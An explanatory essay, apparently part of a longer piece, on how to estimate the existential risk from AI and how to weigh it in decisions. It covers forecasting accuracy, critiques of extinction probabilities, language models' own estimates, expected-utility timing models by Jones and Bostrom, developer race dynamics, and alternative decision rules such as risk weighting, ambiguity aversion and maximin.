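At a Harvard event in March 2026, people new to the subject changed their estimates more often than self-described experts did. The audience listened to Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, and to a discussion of his arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that about an hour of this raised the median risk estimate from the 40% to 60% range to the 60% to 80% range. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic before, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, eight didn't change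 their answer and two lowered it.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than the public, whose typical member would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend.

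Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved. The first three results are on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
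| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The climate questions are a reason for caution about concluding that the experts' 3% for extinction is also closer to the truth. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also made the larger overestimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, and this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

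Faster progress is also a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but it doesn't show whether that AI will have dangerous goals or whether people will be able to correct it. FRI found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of any of the long-term risks, so readers can't yet pick out the best forecasters and adopt their p(doom). The next large set of questions will be decided in 2030.

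The median of all the participants' forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, which does favour using group figures. Combining forecasts cancels mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that people share, such as a tendency to write 5% for anything that seems unlikely. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a response to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, argues that combining baseless numbers only produces a single baseless number, which is too strong as a general rule.

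### The case for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, think governments should ignore these probabilities altogether. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and a number on its own isn't one.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, with a reliable theory, or with a record of good forecasts.
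3. There are no past cases similar enough to human extinction by AI.
4. There is no reliable theory from which to calculate its probability.
5. Nobody has a relevant record of good forecasts.
6. So governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities.

They compare forecasting AI risk with pricing car insurance. An insurer can look at accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a slightly different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Forecasters of AI risk have only cases like animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, which reveal nothing about whether people will lose control of superintelligent machines. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal makes a related point about counting deaths caused by AI so far. The count would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but today's systems aren't the ones people worry will cause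 it.

Astronomers have a usable theory for estimating the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Nothing comparable exists for AI, where the unknowns are future inventions and how governments will behave.

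To support the fifth premise, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never states a probability below 1%. They calculate that the other would need around a hundred million forecasts to score reliably better under one standard scoring formula, and around a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating very small risks.

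This conclusion goes too far because the calculation uses total scores, in which rare events hardly count. Someone who looked only at the rare events would find the problem much sooner. Suppose a forecaster says 1% for 500 events that each have a one in a million chance. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be less than 1%. FRI has been running a similar test by asking people about causes of death for which it knows the true rates. But Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that someone good at estimating deaths from lightning may be no good at estimating extinction from AI, so the fifth premise survives in a weaker form.

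They also expect most of the errors to be overestimates. People go into AI research because they think it will change the world, and within the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment. One common scoring formula also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to give higher numbers to be safe.

The most common reply is that governments can't avoid guessing. AI Impacts argues that anyone deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already guessing how large its benefits and harms will be. Leaving out the numbers makes the guess harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor make such guesses themselves when they write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. One commenter asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

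Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this in advance by putting the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That principle is reasonable for a law that bans something but less convincing as a general rule, because people who might be killed by a technology are also owed some justification by those who build it. An estimate of 0.01% lacks a good basis just as much as 5% does. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the same reader suggested that those policies should also help if it is high.

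Their argument is strongest against false precision. A law that took effect if experts' median p(doom) rose above 5% would be absurd, because a change in the question's wording can easily move the median from 5% to 10%.

### Asking the machines

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general extinction question, word for word. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

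Close agreement among these models is weaker evidence than it would be among 241 independent experts, because the models aren't independent of one another or of the people who have already answered. Developers train them on much of the same text, which may include the survey question and its published results, and then adjust how they respond to sensitive subjects. The models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of the explanations they gave with their answers. The 10% therefore can't be counted as independent support for the surveys.

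Kauk found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end to about 13% at the most expensive. Copying doesn't obviously explain this pattern. More capable models might have a better understanding of what AI can do, or they might have absorbed more of what worried people write about it. Kauk suggests testing this by training models on data that leaves out the published estimates.

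### What survives a tenfold error

Most of the errors described here push small probabilities up, so suppose the researchers' 5% is ten times too high. The corrected figure, 0.5%, is close to the superforecasters' 0.38%, and the tournament shows what people with such a low estimate would prioritize. Hadshar reports that FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity's survival. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. The one exception was that, after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second when asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks.

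Comparisons between one group's estimates of different risks are also fairly reliable. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons and 0.0043% from natural causes such as asteroids. If they tend to exaggerate small probabilities, they have probably exaggerated all three, and the smallest the most, so AI would still rank first after a correction.

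Small differences between estimates, such as one researcher saying 5% and another 8%, or the fall in AI Impacts' mean from 14% to 9% in a year, don't support strong conclusions. An error as large as the one in FRI's experiment with the public would drastically change the expected number of deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.5% chance of extinction means 40 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270.

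If the example respondent's 8% were ten times too high, they would still expect AI to go well and still have some reason to worry. But if it were ten times too low, the risk would be 80%, and they would be wrong to expect AI to go well.

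## When a small chance of disaster outweighs a likely good result

The example respondent thinks AI is more than three times as likely to turn out well as badly. Building it could still be a bad gamble, depending on how bad the worst outcome is compared with how good the best ones are, and on what people could do instead.

The usual way to weigh a gamble is by its expected utility. This is the expected value of its outcomes' utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is, either to the person deciding or by some ethical standard. (Some philosophers reject this rule for catastrophic risks, or think nobody may take such a gamble on behalf of people who haven't agreed to it.) Suppose the respondent gives an extremely good outcome +100, a good one +30, a neutral one 0 and a bad one −30, and leaves the extinction-level outcome at −X for now:

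0.20 × 100 + 0.45 × 30 + 0.15 × 0 − 0.12 × 30 − 0.08X = 29.9 − 0.08X

The result is negative when X is above about 374. So the gamble looks good to someone who thinks extinction is twice as bad as the best outcome is good, and terrible to someone who thinks it is ten times as bad.

To find X, the respondent could imagine choosing between a certain neutral future and a gamble whose only possible outcomes are an extremely good future and extinction. If they would gamble only when the chance of extinction was below 10%, their X is 900, because 0.9 × 100 = 0.1 × 900. The expected utility of building AI is then −42.1. They would accept almost a 10% risk of extinction if the future were otherwise certain to be extremely good, but they should refuse an 8% risk here because AI's most likely result is only "on balance good".

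The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which going ahead and the alternative have equal expected utility. The respondent's other credences give an average utility of 32.5 (29.9 ÷ 0.92) if AI doesn't cause an extinction-level outcome. If such an outcome has a utility of −X and the alternative has a utility of 0, the break-even risk is 32.5 ÷ (32.5 + X), which is 14% when X is 200 and about 3% when X is 1,000.

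### Building now, later or never

If building AI now has positive expected utility, it is better than an alternative worth 0, but waiting might be better still. Suppose ten more years of safety work would halve the respondent's 8% chance of disaster to 4%, with the other four credences rising in proportion, and that waiting would lose 5 points because some people die before AI can help them and everyone else gets the benefits late. Building later is then worth 0.96 × 32.5 − 0.04X − 5. The table compares this with building now and with never building, which counts as 0.

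| X | Build now | Build in ten years | Never build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +25.9 | +24.2 | 0 | Now |
| 200 | +13.9 | +18.2 | 0 | Later |
| 600 | −18.1 | +2.2 | 0 | Later |
| 1,000 | −50.1 | −13.8 | 0 | Never |

Building now has a positive expected utility when X is 200, but waiting is better. When X is 600, building now has a negative expected utility, but waiting and then building is still better than giving up on AI. This depends on the wait making AI safer. If the risk stayed at 8%, waiting would lose 5 points with no benefit.

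### Economic growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) uses the value that people already place on their own lives. He starts from a typical American figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 for each remaining year, or about six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000.

In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If life is worth six times consumption, a 1% chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead. If the yearly risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12% and society should never start. Jones made up the rates, but they show how a small disagreement about risk can reverse the decision.

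As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should therefore stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

- With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. Society should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% total risk of extinction.
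- With stronger curvature, which Jones represents by setting a number called gamma to 2, utility has a ceiling. If a year at today's American living standard is worth 6, a year with infinite wealth is worth only 7. Society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

Jones's second model is closer to the respondent's situation, because the whole extinction risk comes at once, when society adopts AI. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% with it. Later years count for less, partly because people are impatient and partly because some of them will have died. With gamma at 2, the future's total value is 325 without AI and 341.7 with AI if humanity survives. Adopting AI is worthwhile if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, so the break-even risk is 4.9%.

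Jones also tries a "singularity", in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich immediately, and a version in which AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. These are the break-even risks:

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (gamma 1.01) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
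| Gamma 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Gamma 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If gamma is 2, the respondent's 8% risk is too high to accept even for infinite wealth, but easily worth accepting for a doubled lifespan. Greater wealth can raise a person's utility in a given year only up to a limit, while a second century of life is worth about as much as the first, apart from the lower weight on later years. So whether the respondent should accept the gamble depends more on what AI does for medicine than on what it does for the economy.

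The acceptable risk also depends on who is deciding. With gamma at 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their yearly consumption, and should accept up to a 4% yearly risk of extinction in return for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. These two people could want opposite policies even if they agreed completely about the dangers of AI.

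One weakness of the second model is that society must adopt AI now or never. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until safety work can't lower the risk any further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow for pauses. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden reported cases in which some pause is best. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, so their break-even risks would be lower than those in the table.

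### Paying to lower the risk

Society can also spend money on making AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of the population. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high.

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP every year. Lowering the risk from the respondent's 8% to 7% would be worth that much, even if no one could eliminate it.

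The main uncertainty is how much safety a given amount of money buys. Jones varies this in a fuller model and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year, roughly $300 billion for the United States, is justified in most scenarios. The result doesn't depend on valuing future generations, so even people who care only about those now alive have reason to pay for safety work.

### Counting only people now alive

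The philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts only people now alive, but is much more in favour of speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing AI to a risky operation for someone who will otherwise die of heart disease. He says this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than humans might be able to cure most of what kills them, including old age.

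Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching superintelligence would then raise life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97%, because the chance of survival times 1,400 would be more than 40. Even if AI added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

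That 97% is far above Jones's break-even risks, which are at most 30.4% with gamma at 2 or 3. The main reason is that Bostrom's simplest model gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Even if the people in Jones's model also lived for 1,400 years, its break-even risk would be only about 50%, with gamma at 2 and 10% growth.

The 97% applies only if the choice is between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long people should wait while safety work lowers the risk. Suppose the risk starts at the respondent's 8% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it to 7.2%, which saves 0.8% of people on average. But in Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of people die of other causes during that year, so more people die from waiting than are saved by it. Under the model's formula, the respondent should launch immediately unless safety work lowers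 the risk by more than about 24% a year. If it halves the risk every year, they should wait about 15 months, by which time the risk is 3.4%.

Bostrom's 2.5% annual death rate is too high for short delays. He uses it because a constant rate at that level gives an average of 40 more years of life. But most people alive today won't die until they are old, and 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year. With that rate in the same formula, the respondent should wait if safety work lowers the risk by more than about 7.5% a year. An improvement of 10% a year, which Bostrom calls moderate, would then justify a delay of about two and a half years.

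In other versions of Bostrom's model, caring less about the distant future usually favours a later launch, and so does assuming that extra years become less valuable the longer people live. Expecting AI to make life better as well as longer favours an earlier launch. The best date also differs from person to person, since someone with terminal cancer is much less likely than a healthy 20-year-old to live until a safer system is ready.

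Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a system that can replace humans, because they can then test that system and use its help. The paper therefore favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach it sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A badly planned pause could make things worse by coming too early, pushing the work into secret military projects, or lasting forever. It might also let computing power build up, making progress dangerously fast when the pause ends.

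In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström counts the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, but a reader who remembers only the 97% figure could easily think it does.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that living people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and the paper's model leaves out those wishes. Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to live, which favours developing superintelligence sooner, and that the paper examines one moral view without endorsing it as the whole truth.

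Another reader noted that some outcomes could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used AI to rule everyone else forever. Bostrom's calculations give death a value of zero and include no outcomes below that. Others thought the paper should have paid more attention to ways of extending life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer wait for superintelligence better for people now alive.

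Risk in the paper means the risk of people dying. If 3 of the respondent's 8 percentage points are for a future where people live comfortably under the permanent control of machines, Bostrom's model should use 5%, which strengthens the case for speed. Someone who considers the loss of human control a disaster in itself would have good reason to object to leaving those 3 points out.

### Counting future generations

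On other moral views, people in future centuries matter as much as those alive now. Extinction would then be a far greater loss than the deaths of today's 8 billion people. If humanity could otherwise last for a million years, delaying AI's benefits by one year would lose about a millionth of the future's value. Lowering the extinction risk from 8% to 7.2% would save an expected 0.8% of that value, which is 8,000 times as much.

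People who hold this view still can't delay the launch forever, because something else might wipe out humanity in the meantime. Suppose the yearly chance of that is 0.1%. The best launch date is the one that gives humanity the highest chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. The table shows how long someone who starts with the respondent's 8% estimate should wait on each view.

| Yearly reduction in AI risk | People now alive, Bostrom's death rate | People now alive, actual death rate | All generations |
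|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 2.6 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 1.2 years | 3.0 years | 5.8 years |

In the middle row, one person should launch immediately and another should wait 20 years. They agree about the risk and how quickly it is falling, but disagree about whose lives count. As the top row shows, caring about future generations isn't always a reason to delay. If safety work achieves almost nothing, waiting adds other dangers without removing this one. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and found that selfish people should accept even more risk.

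In Jones's model, with gamma at 2 and a singularity, putting more weight on the future lowers the break-even risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises to 91.2%. Future people would live longer too, and in the model a lower death rate also makes the population grow faster, so giving weight to the future makes AI's benefits look enormous. But this again assumes that society must adopt AI now or never get the longer lives. If people could get them from a safer system a few decades later, there would be no reason to accept a 91% chance of extinction.

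The most common objection to counting all future generations equally is that it would require too much sacrifice from people alive today. At today's rate, about 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year wait for AI, and successful AI might have saved many of them. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that the view would justify reducing the risk of extinction even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices, and that democratic governments therefore can't base their policy on it. They think governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

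Some philosophers also doubt that creating more happy people is a moral gain. They could still want to avoid extinction for the sake of people now alive, many of whom care a great deal about what happens after they die. Bostrom's model leaves out that concern, and the calculation for all generations exaggerates it, so a government following its citizens' wishes would probably wait longer than the first implies but not as long as the second.

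### When developers compete

The calculations so far assume that somebody can choose a launch date for the whole world. In practice, several companies are trying to launch first, and each has to account for what the others will do.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a May 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. A company that spends more on speed is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a catastrophe. With more competitors, each company puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the overall risk rises. Beyond a certain market size, the companies keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

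An invented case shows how that can be rational. Two companies are racing, the winner gets 100, and a catastrophe costs each company 1,000 whether or not it raced. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 8%. If one drops out, the other races alone and the risk is 6%. If both stop, neither gains or loses anything.

- Staying in the race is worth 0.92 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.08 × 1,000 = −34.
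- Dropping out alone is worth −0.06 × 1,000 = −60.

Both companies would be better off if both stopped, but either would be worse off stopping alone. Dziuda likewise told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company even if it had left the market, so it may as well stay and hope to win. An executive can therefore sincerely warn about AI and ask for regulation that binds every company while continuing to build.

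Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that limiting each company's resources slows development, but when there are few competitors it can also make AI more dangerous, because companies cut back on safety. A government project that put safety first might make private companies more cautious. A company might also get its rivals to slow down if it could convincingly promise to go slower itself.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about such promises. Gan models three companies developing AI from the point where it can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit, it takes 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%. If only one company keeps to the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and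 the risk falls much less.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an illustrative scenario, and they aren't forecasts. They also don't carry over to the example respondent, because Gan couldn't get the model to reproduce the assumed racing speed when the risk at full speed was below about 11.8%. The direction of the result is more useful than its size. Each company will take more risk than the companies would choose together, because it gets the whole benefit of being faster but bears only part of the danger it creates.

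Companies can sometimes show restraint even while competing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. A disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible whenever AI's capabilities get ahead of safety research. If the danger is high enough, racing at full speed forever is no longer in both companies' interest, and they can keep pace with safety research without a government forcing them to. If the danger is low, they race. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

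A moderate danger could therefore be harder to manage than a severe one, because it may be high enough to worry the public but too low to restrain the companies. Secrecy also makes restraint harder. If a company can hide its progress, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from breaking a slowdown.

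## Other rules for choosing under a risk of catastrophe

Under expected utility theory, an 8% chance of losing 500 points is as bad as a certain loss of 40 points. Some decision theorists think a person can reasonably consider the 8% chance worse. Others doubt that anyone should use a single figure like 8% in the calculation when experts' estimates differ so widely. Still others think that good odds don't entitle a company to risk the lives of people who haven't agreed to it.

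To compare these views in a simplified case, suppose advanced AI has a 92% chance of being worth +100 and an 8% chance of causing an extinction-level outcome worth −500, while not building it is worth 0. The expected utility of building it is 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 500 = +52.

### Extra weight for the worst outcomes

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises a rival called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements on it. Anyone who takes the bet is sure of at least −500, and has a 92% chance of getting 600 more than that:

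−500 + 0.92 × 600 = +52

So far this is only expected utility, calculated in a different order. But Buchak lets people replace the 92% with a smaller number if they care more about what happens when things go badly than when they go well. A cautious person might square the 92%, and a more cautious one might cube it.

| Weight on a probability p | Weight on the 8% disaster | Value of the bet | Break-even risk |
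|---|---|---|---|
| p (expected utility) | 8% | +52 | 16.7% |
| p² | 15.4% | +8 | 8.7% |
| p³ | 22.1% | −33 | 5.9% |

People in all three rows believe that the chance of disaster is 8%. They differ only in how much it counts in their decision.

With more than two outcomes, the weight on each improvement depends on the chance of doing at least that well. The example respondent valued an extremely good outcome at +100 and extinction at −X, and building AI had positive expected utility as long as X was below about 374. If the respondent squares the probabilities, X has to be below about 60 for building AI to still have positive value. They would have to consider extinction less bad than an extremely good future is good, which few people do.

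Buchak argues that this caution can be rational because utilities and probabilities don't settle how to weigh a better good case against a worse bad case. A person may take the average, or may put more value on prudence, which means making sure the worst case isn't too bad. This caution is separate from the fact that extra wealth matters less the richer someone is, which the +100 and −500 already take into account.

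Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book on the theory, describes a well-known puzzle that supports this view, the Allais paradox. It involves two choices:

- An OK prize for certain, or an 89% chance of the OK prize, a 10% chance of a good one and a 1% chance of a bad one.
- An 11% chance of the OK prize, or a 10% chance of the good one, with the bad prize otherwise.

A reasonable person might take the certain prize in one case and the 10% chance in the other. But in both cases the options differ only in the same 11% of situations, so anyone who maximises expected utility must favour the larger prize in both cases or in neither. Risk weighting allows the person to hold both preferences. If the prizes are worth 15, 10 and 0, and the person squares the probability of getting at least each prize, the certain prize is worth 10 and the gamble against it 9.85, while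 the 11% chance of the smaller prize is worth 0.12 and the 10% chance of the larger one 0.15.

This flexibility can lead a person to make a choice before a test that they will want to change whatever the test shows. Suppose a cautious release of an AI model is worth 10 for certain. The model has an 89% chance of being ordinary, in which case a full release is worth 10.1. If the model is unusual, a full release has a 10 in 11 chance of being worth 15 and a 1 in 11 chance of being worth 0. A test can reveal only whether the model is ordinary or unusual. Before the test, a person who squares the probabilities values a full release at 9.95 and chooses the cautious one. After the test, the person values a full release at 10.1 if the model is ordinary and 12.4 if it is unusual. Both values exceed 10, so the person wants to switch to a full release after either result.

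Briggs explains how a bookmaker could exploit this pattern by charging the person a fee to switch or to keep the test result secret. Buchak answers that people can avoid being exploited by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. Another answer is that people can foresee their later choices, and that paying not to learn the result may then be sensible. For decisions about AI, the first answer seems better, because few people would trust a regulator who paid not to see the result of a safety test.

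Pettigrew's *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) mentions a simpler worry, that people who depart from expected utility have preferences that don't match their own estimates of each option's value. This persuades only those who already think that the right estimate of an option's value is the probability-weighted average of the values it might have.

### Whether caution makes sense in the long run

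The economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma, 2018) shows that someone who squares the probabilities and values every dollar equally would do the same. A single bet is worth −$25 to them, but a series of a hundred is worth about $4,000 because the chance of losing money overall is below 0.5%. They would accept any series of three or more bets.

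Thoma argues that because life is a long series of gambles, people who consider the whole series will make approximately the same choices under risk weighting as under expected utility. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* extends the argument to moral decisions, such as a choice between saving 400 patients for certain and an even chance of saving 1,000 or none. If health agencies faced a hundred such choices and always took the gamble, they would have only a 2.8% chance of saving fewer people than if they always played safe. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2021) defends risk aversion against such arguments.

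Even if Thoma and Zhao are right, their reasoning doesn't apply well to extinction. A long series of bets is safe because later wins make up for earlier losses, but there are no later wins after extinction. Zhao excludes series in which one decision has much higher stakes than all the others combined. So the example respondent can ignore risk when giving to charity and still be more cautious about AI than someone who maximizes expected utility.

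Caution about the worst outcome doesn't always favour preventing extinction, though, because some futures might be worse than extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) considers a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion years of great happiness and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion years of equally great misery. By expected utility, people should donate to prevent extinction, since the happy future is 100 times as likely. But someone who squares the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome gives the happy future a weight of one in 10 billion and the miserable one a weight of about two in 10 million, or 2,000 times as much. On Pettigrew's other assumptions, that person should donate to a charity that works to end humanity painlessly.

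Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something in the premises must be wrong, but doesn't take a position on what. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that even a very risk-averse person might do better to work directly on the dangers of a long future than to end it early. That seems right for AI, since someone who fears a permanent AI-run tyranny more than extinction can try to prevent the tyranny.

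### When experts disagree about the odds

Risk weighting still requires a starting probability, but someone who has read the arguments may be able to say only that the risk is between 1% and 20%.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In one version of his problem, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single credence can explain this, because preferring the first urn for both bets implies a credence below 50% in drawing red from the second urn and below 50% in drawing black, but the two must add up to 100%.

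This dislike of unknown odds is called ambiguity aversion. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned it into a rule under which a person calculates each option's expected utility at every probability in the plausible range, then chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest. In the simplified bet, building AI is worth +94 if the risk is 1% and −20 if the risk is 20%. Not building is worth 0 either way, so under the rule, not building is the better choice. Someone who used the midpoint, 10.5%, would value building at +37 and go ahead. A milder version of the rule also gives some weight to the best case, and building becomes the better choice once that weight is above about 18%.

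The main problem with the rule is that the bottom of the range makes no difference here. A person who thinks the risk is between 1% and 20% must make the same choice as someone who thinks it is between 19% and 20%. If they widen the range to include Yudkowsky's estimate of over 95%, the value of building falls below −470. The decision therefore depends largely on which experts they take seriously.

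The rule can also count against waiting. Suppose a ten-year delay would subtract 5 points and might lower the risk to 0.5%, but might instead push development into secret military projects and raise the risk to 25%. In the worst case, waiting and then building is worth −55, compared with −20 for building now. Never building is still best at 0, but a government without that option would have to build now to follow the rule.

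Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* treats ambiguity aversion and the wish to avoid the worst outcomes as separate attitudes, and they can conflict. Suppose a safety project would lower the risk of extinction by somewhere between zero and two percentage points. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes has a strong reason to fund it, but a person who dislikes ambiguity may prefer to buy malaria nets, whose effects are well known.

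### Precaution and the worst case

A person who doesn't trust probabilities at all can use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of building AI is worth −500 and not building it is worth 0, so maximin forbids building. It would forbid building even if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion and success were worth a million points.

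The extreme case of risk weighting gives no weight to possible gains above the worst outcome. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, compares such an attitude to that of a person who never drives because there might be an accident. Such a person is consistent but places too much importance on the worst case.

Maximin is more attractive when people have no idea of the probabilities. The philosopher John Rawls used it for a situation in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it or how likely each place is. John Harsanyi thought that people in this position should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility. Someone who puts the risk from AI between 1% and 20% knows little about the probability, but more than the people in Rawls's situation know about theirs.

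Governments more often appeal to a precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, this mild principle would only prevent companies from using experts' disagreement as an excuse to do nothing. A stricter version would forbid a technology until its makers showed it was safe.

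The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strict precaution forbids every option, including inaction. If AI is delayed, people it could have cured might die, and nobody can show that a delay is safe either. Maximin has a similar problem. The simplified bet assigned a value of 0 to not building AI, but humanity could also die out without AI, perhaps in a pandemic that AI would have prevented. Both options then have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally.

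Maximin could be repaired by choosing the option with the lowest chance of the worst outcome, the same test used to find the best launch date for all generations. But this requires estimates of how dangerous AI is and how quickly safety work helps, and people turn to maximin to avoid relying on those estimates. Strict precaution may still be a good rule for deciding who has to produce the evidence, but it can't be used to work out how long to wait.

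### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similarly drastic conclusion from expected utility itself. His argument about climate change concerns how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as its severity increases.

Suppose, as in Jones's model with gamma at 2, that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to a society whose consumption has halved, sixteen times as much if it has halved twice, and so on. Suppose also that the chance of exactly one halving is 1/2, the chance of exactly two is 1/4, and the chance of exactly three is 1/8. The expected value of saving one dollar for this future, compared with spending it today, is:

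1/2 × 4 + 1/4 × 16 + 1/8 × 64 + … = 2 + 4 + 8 + …

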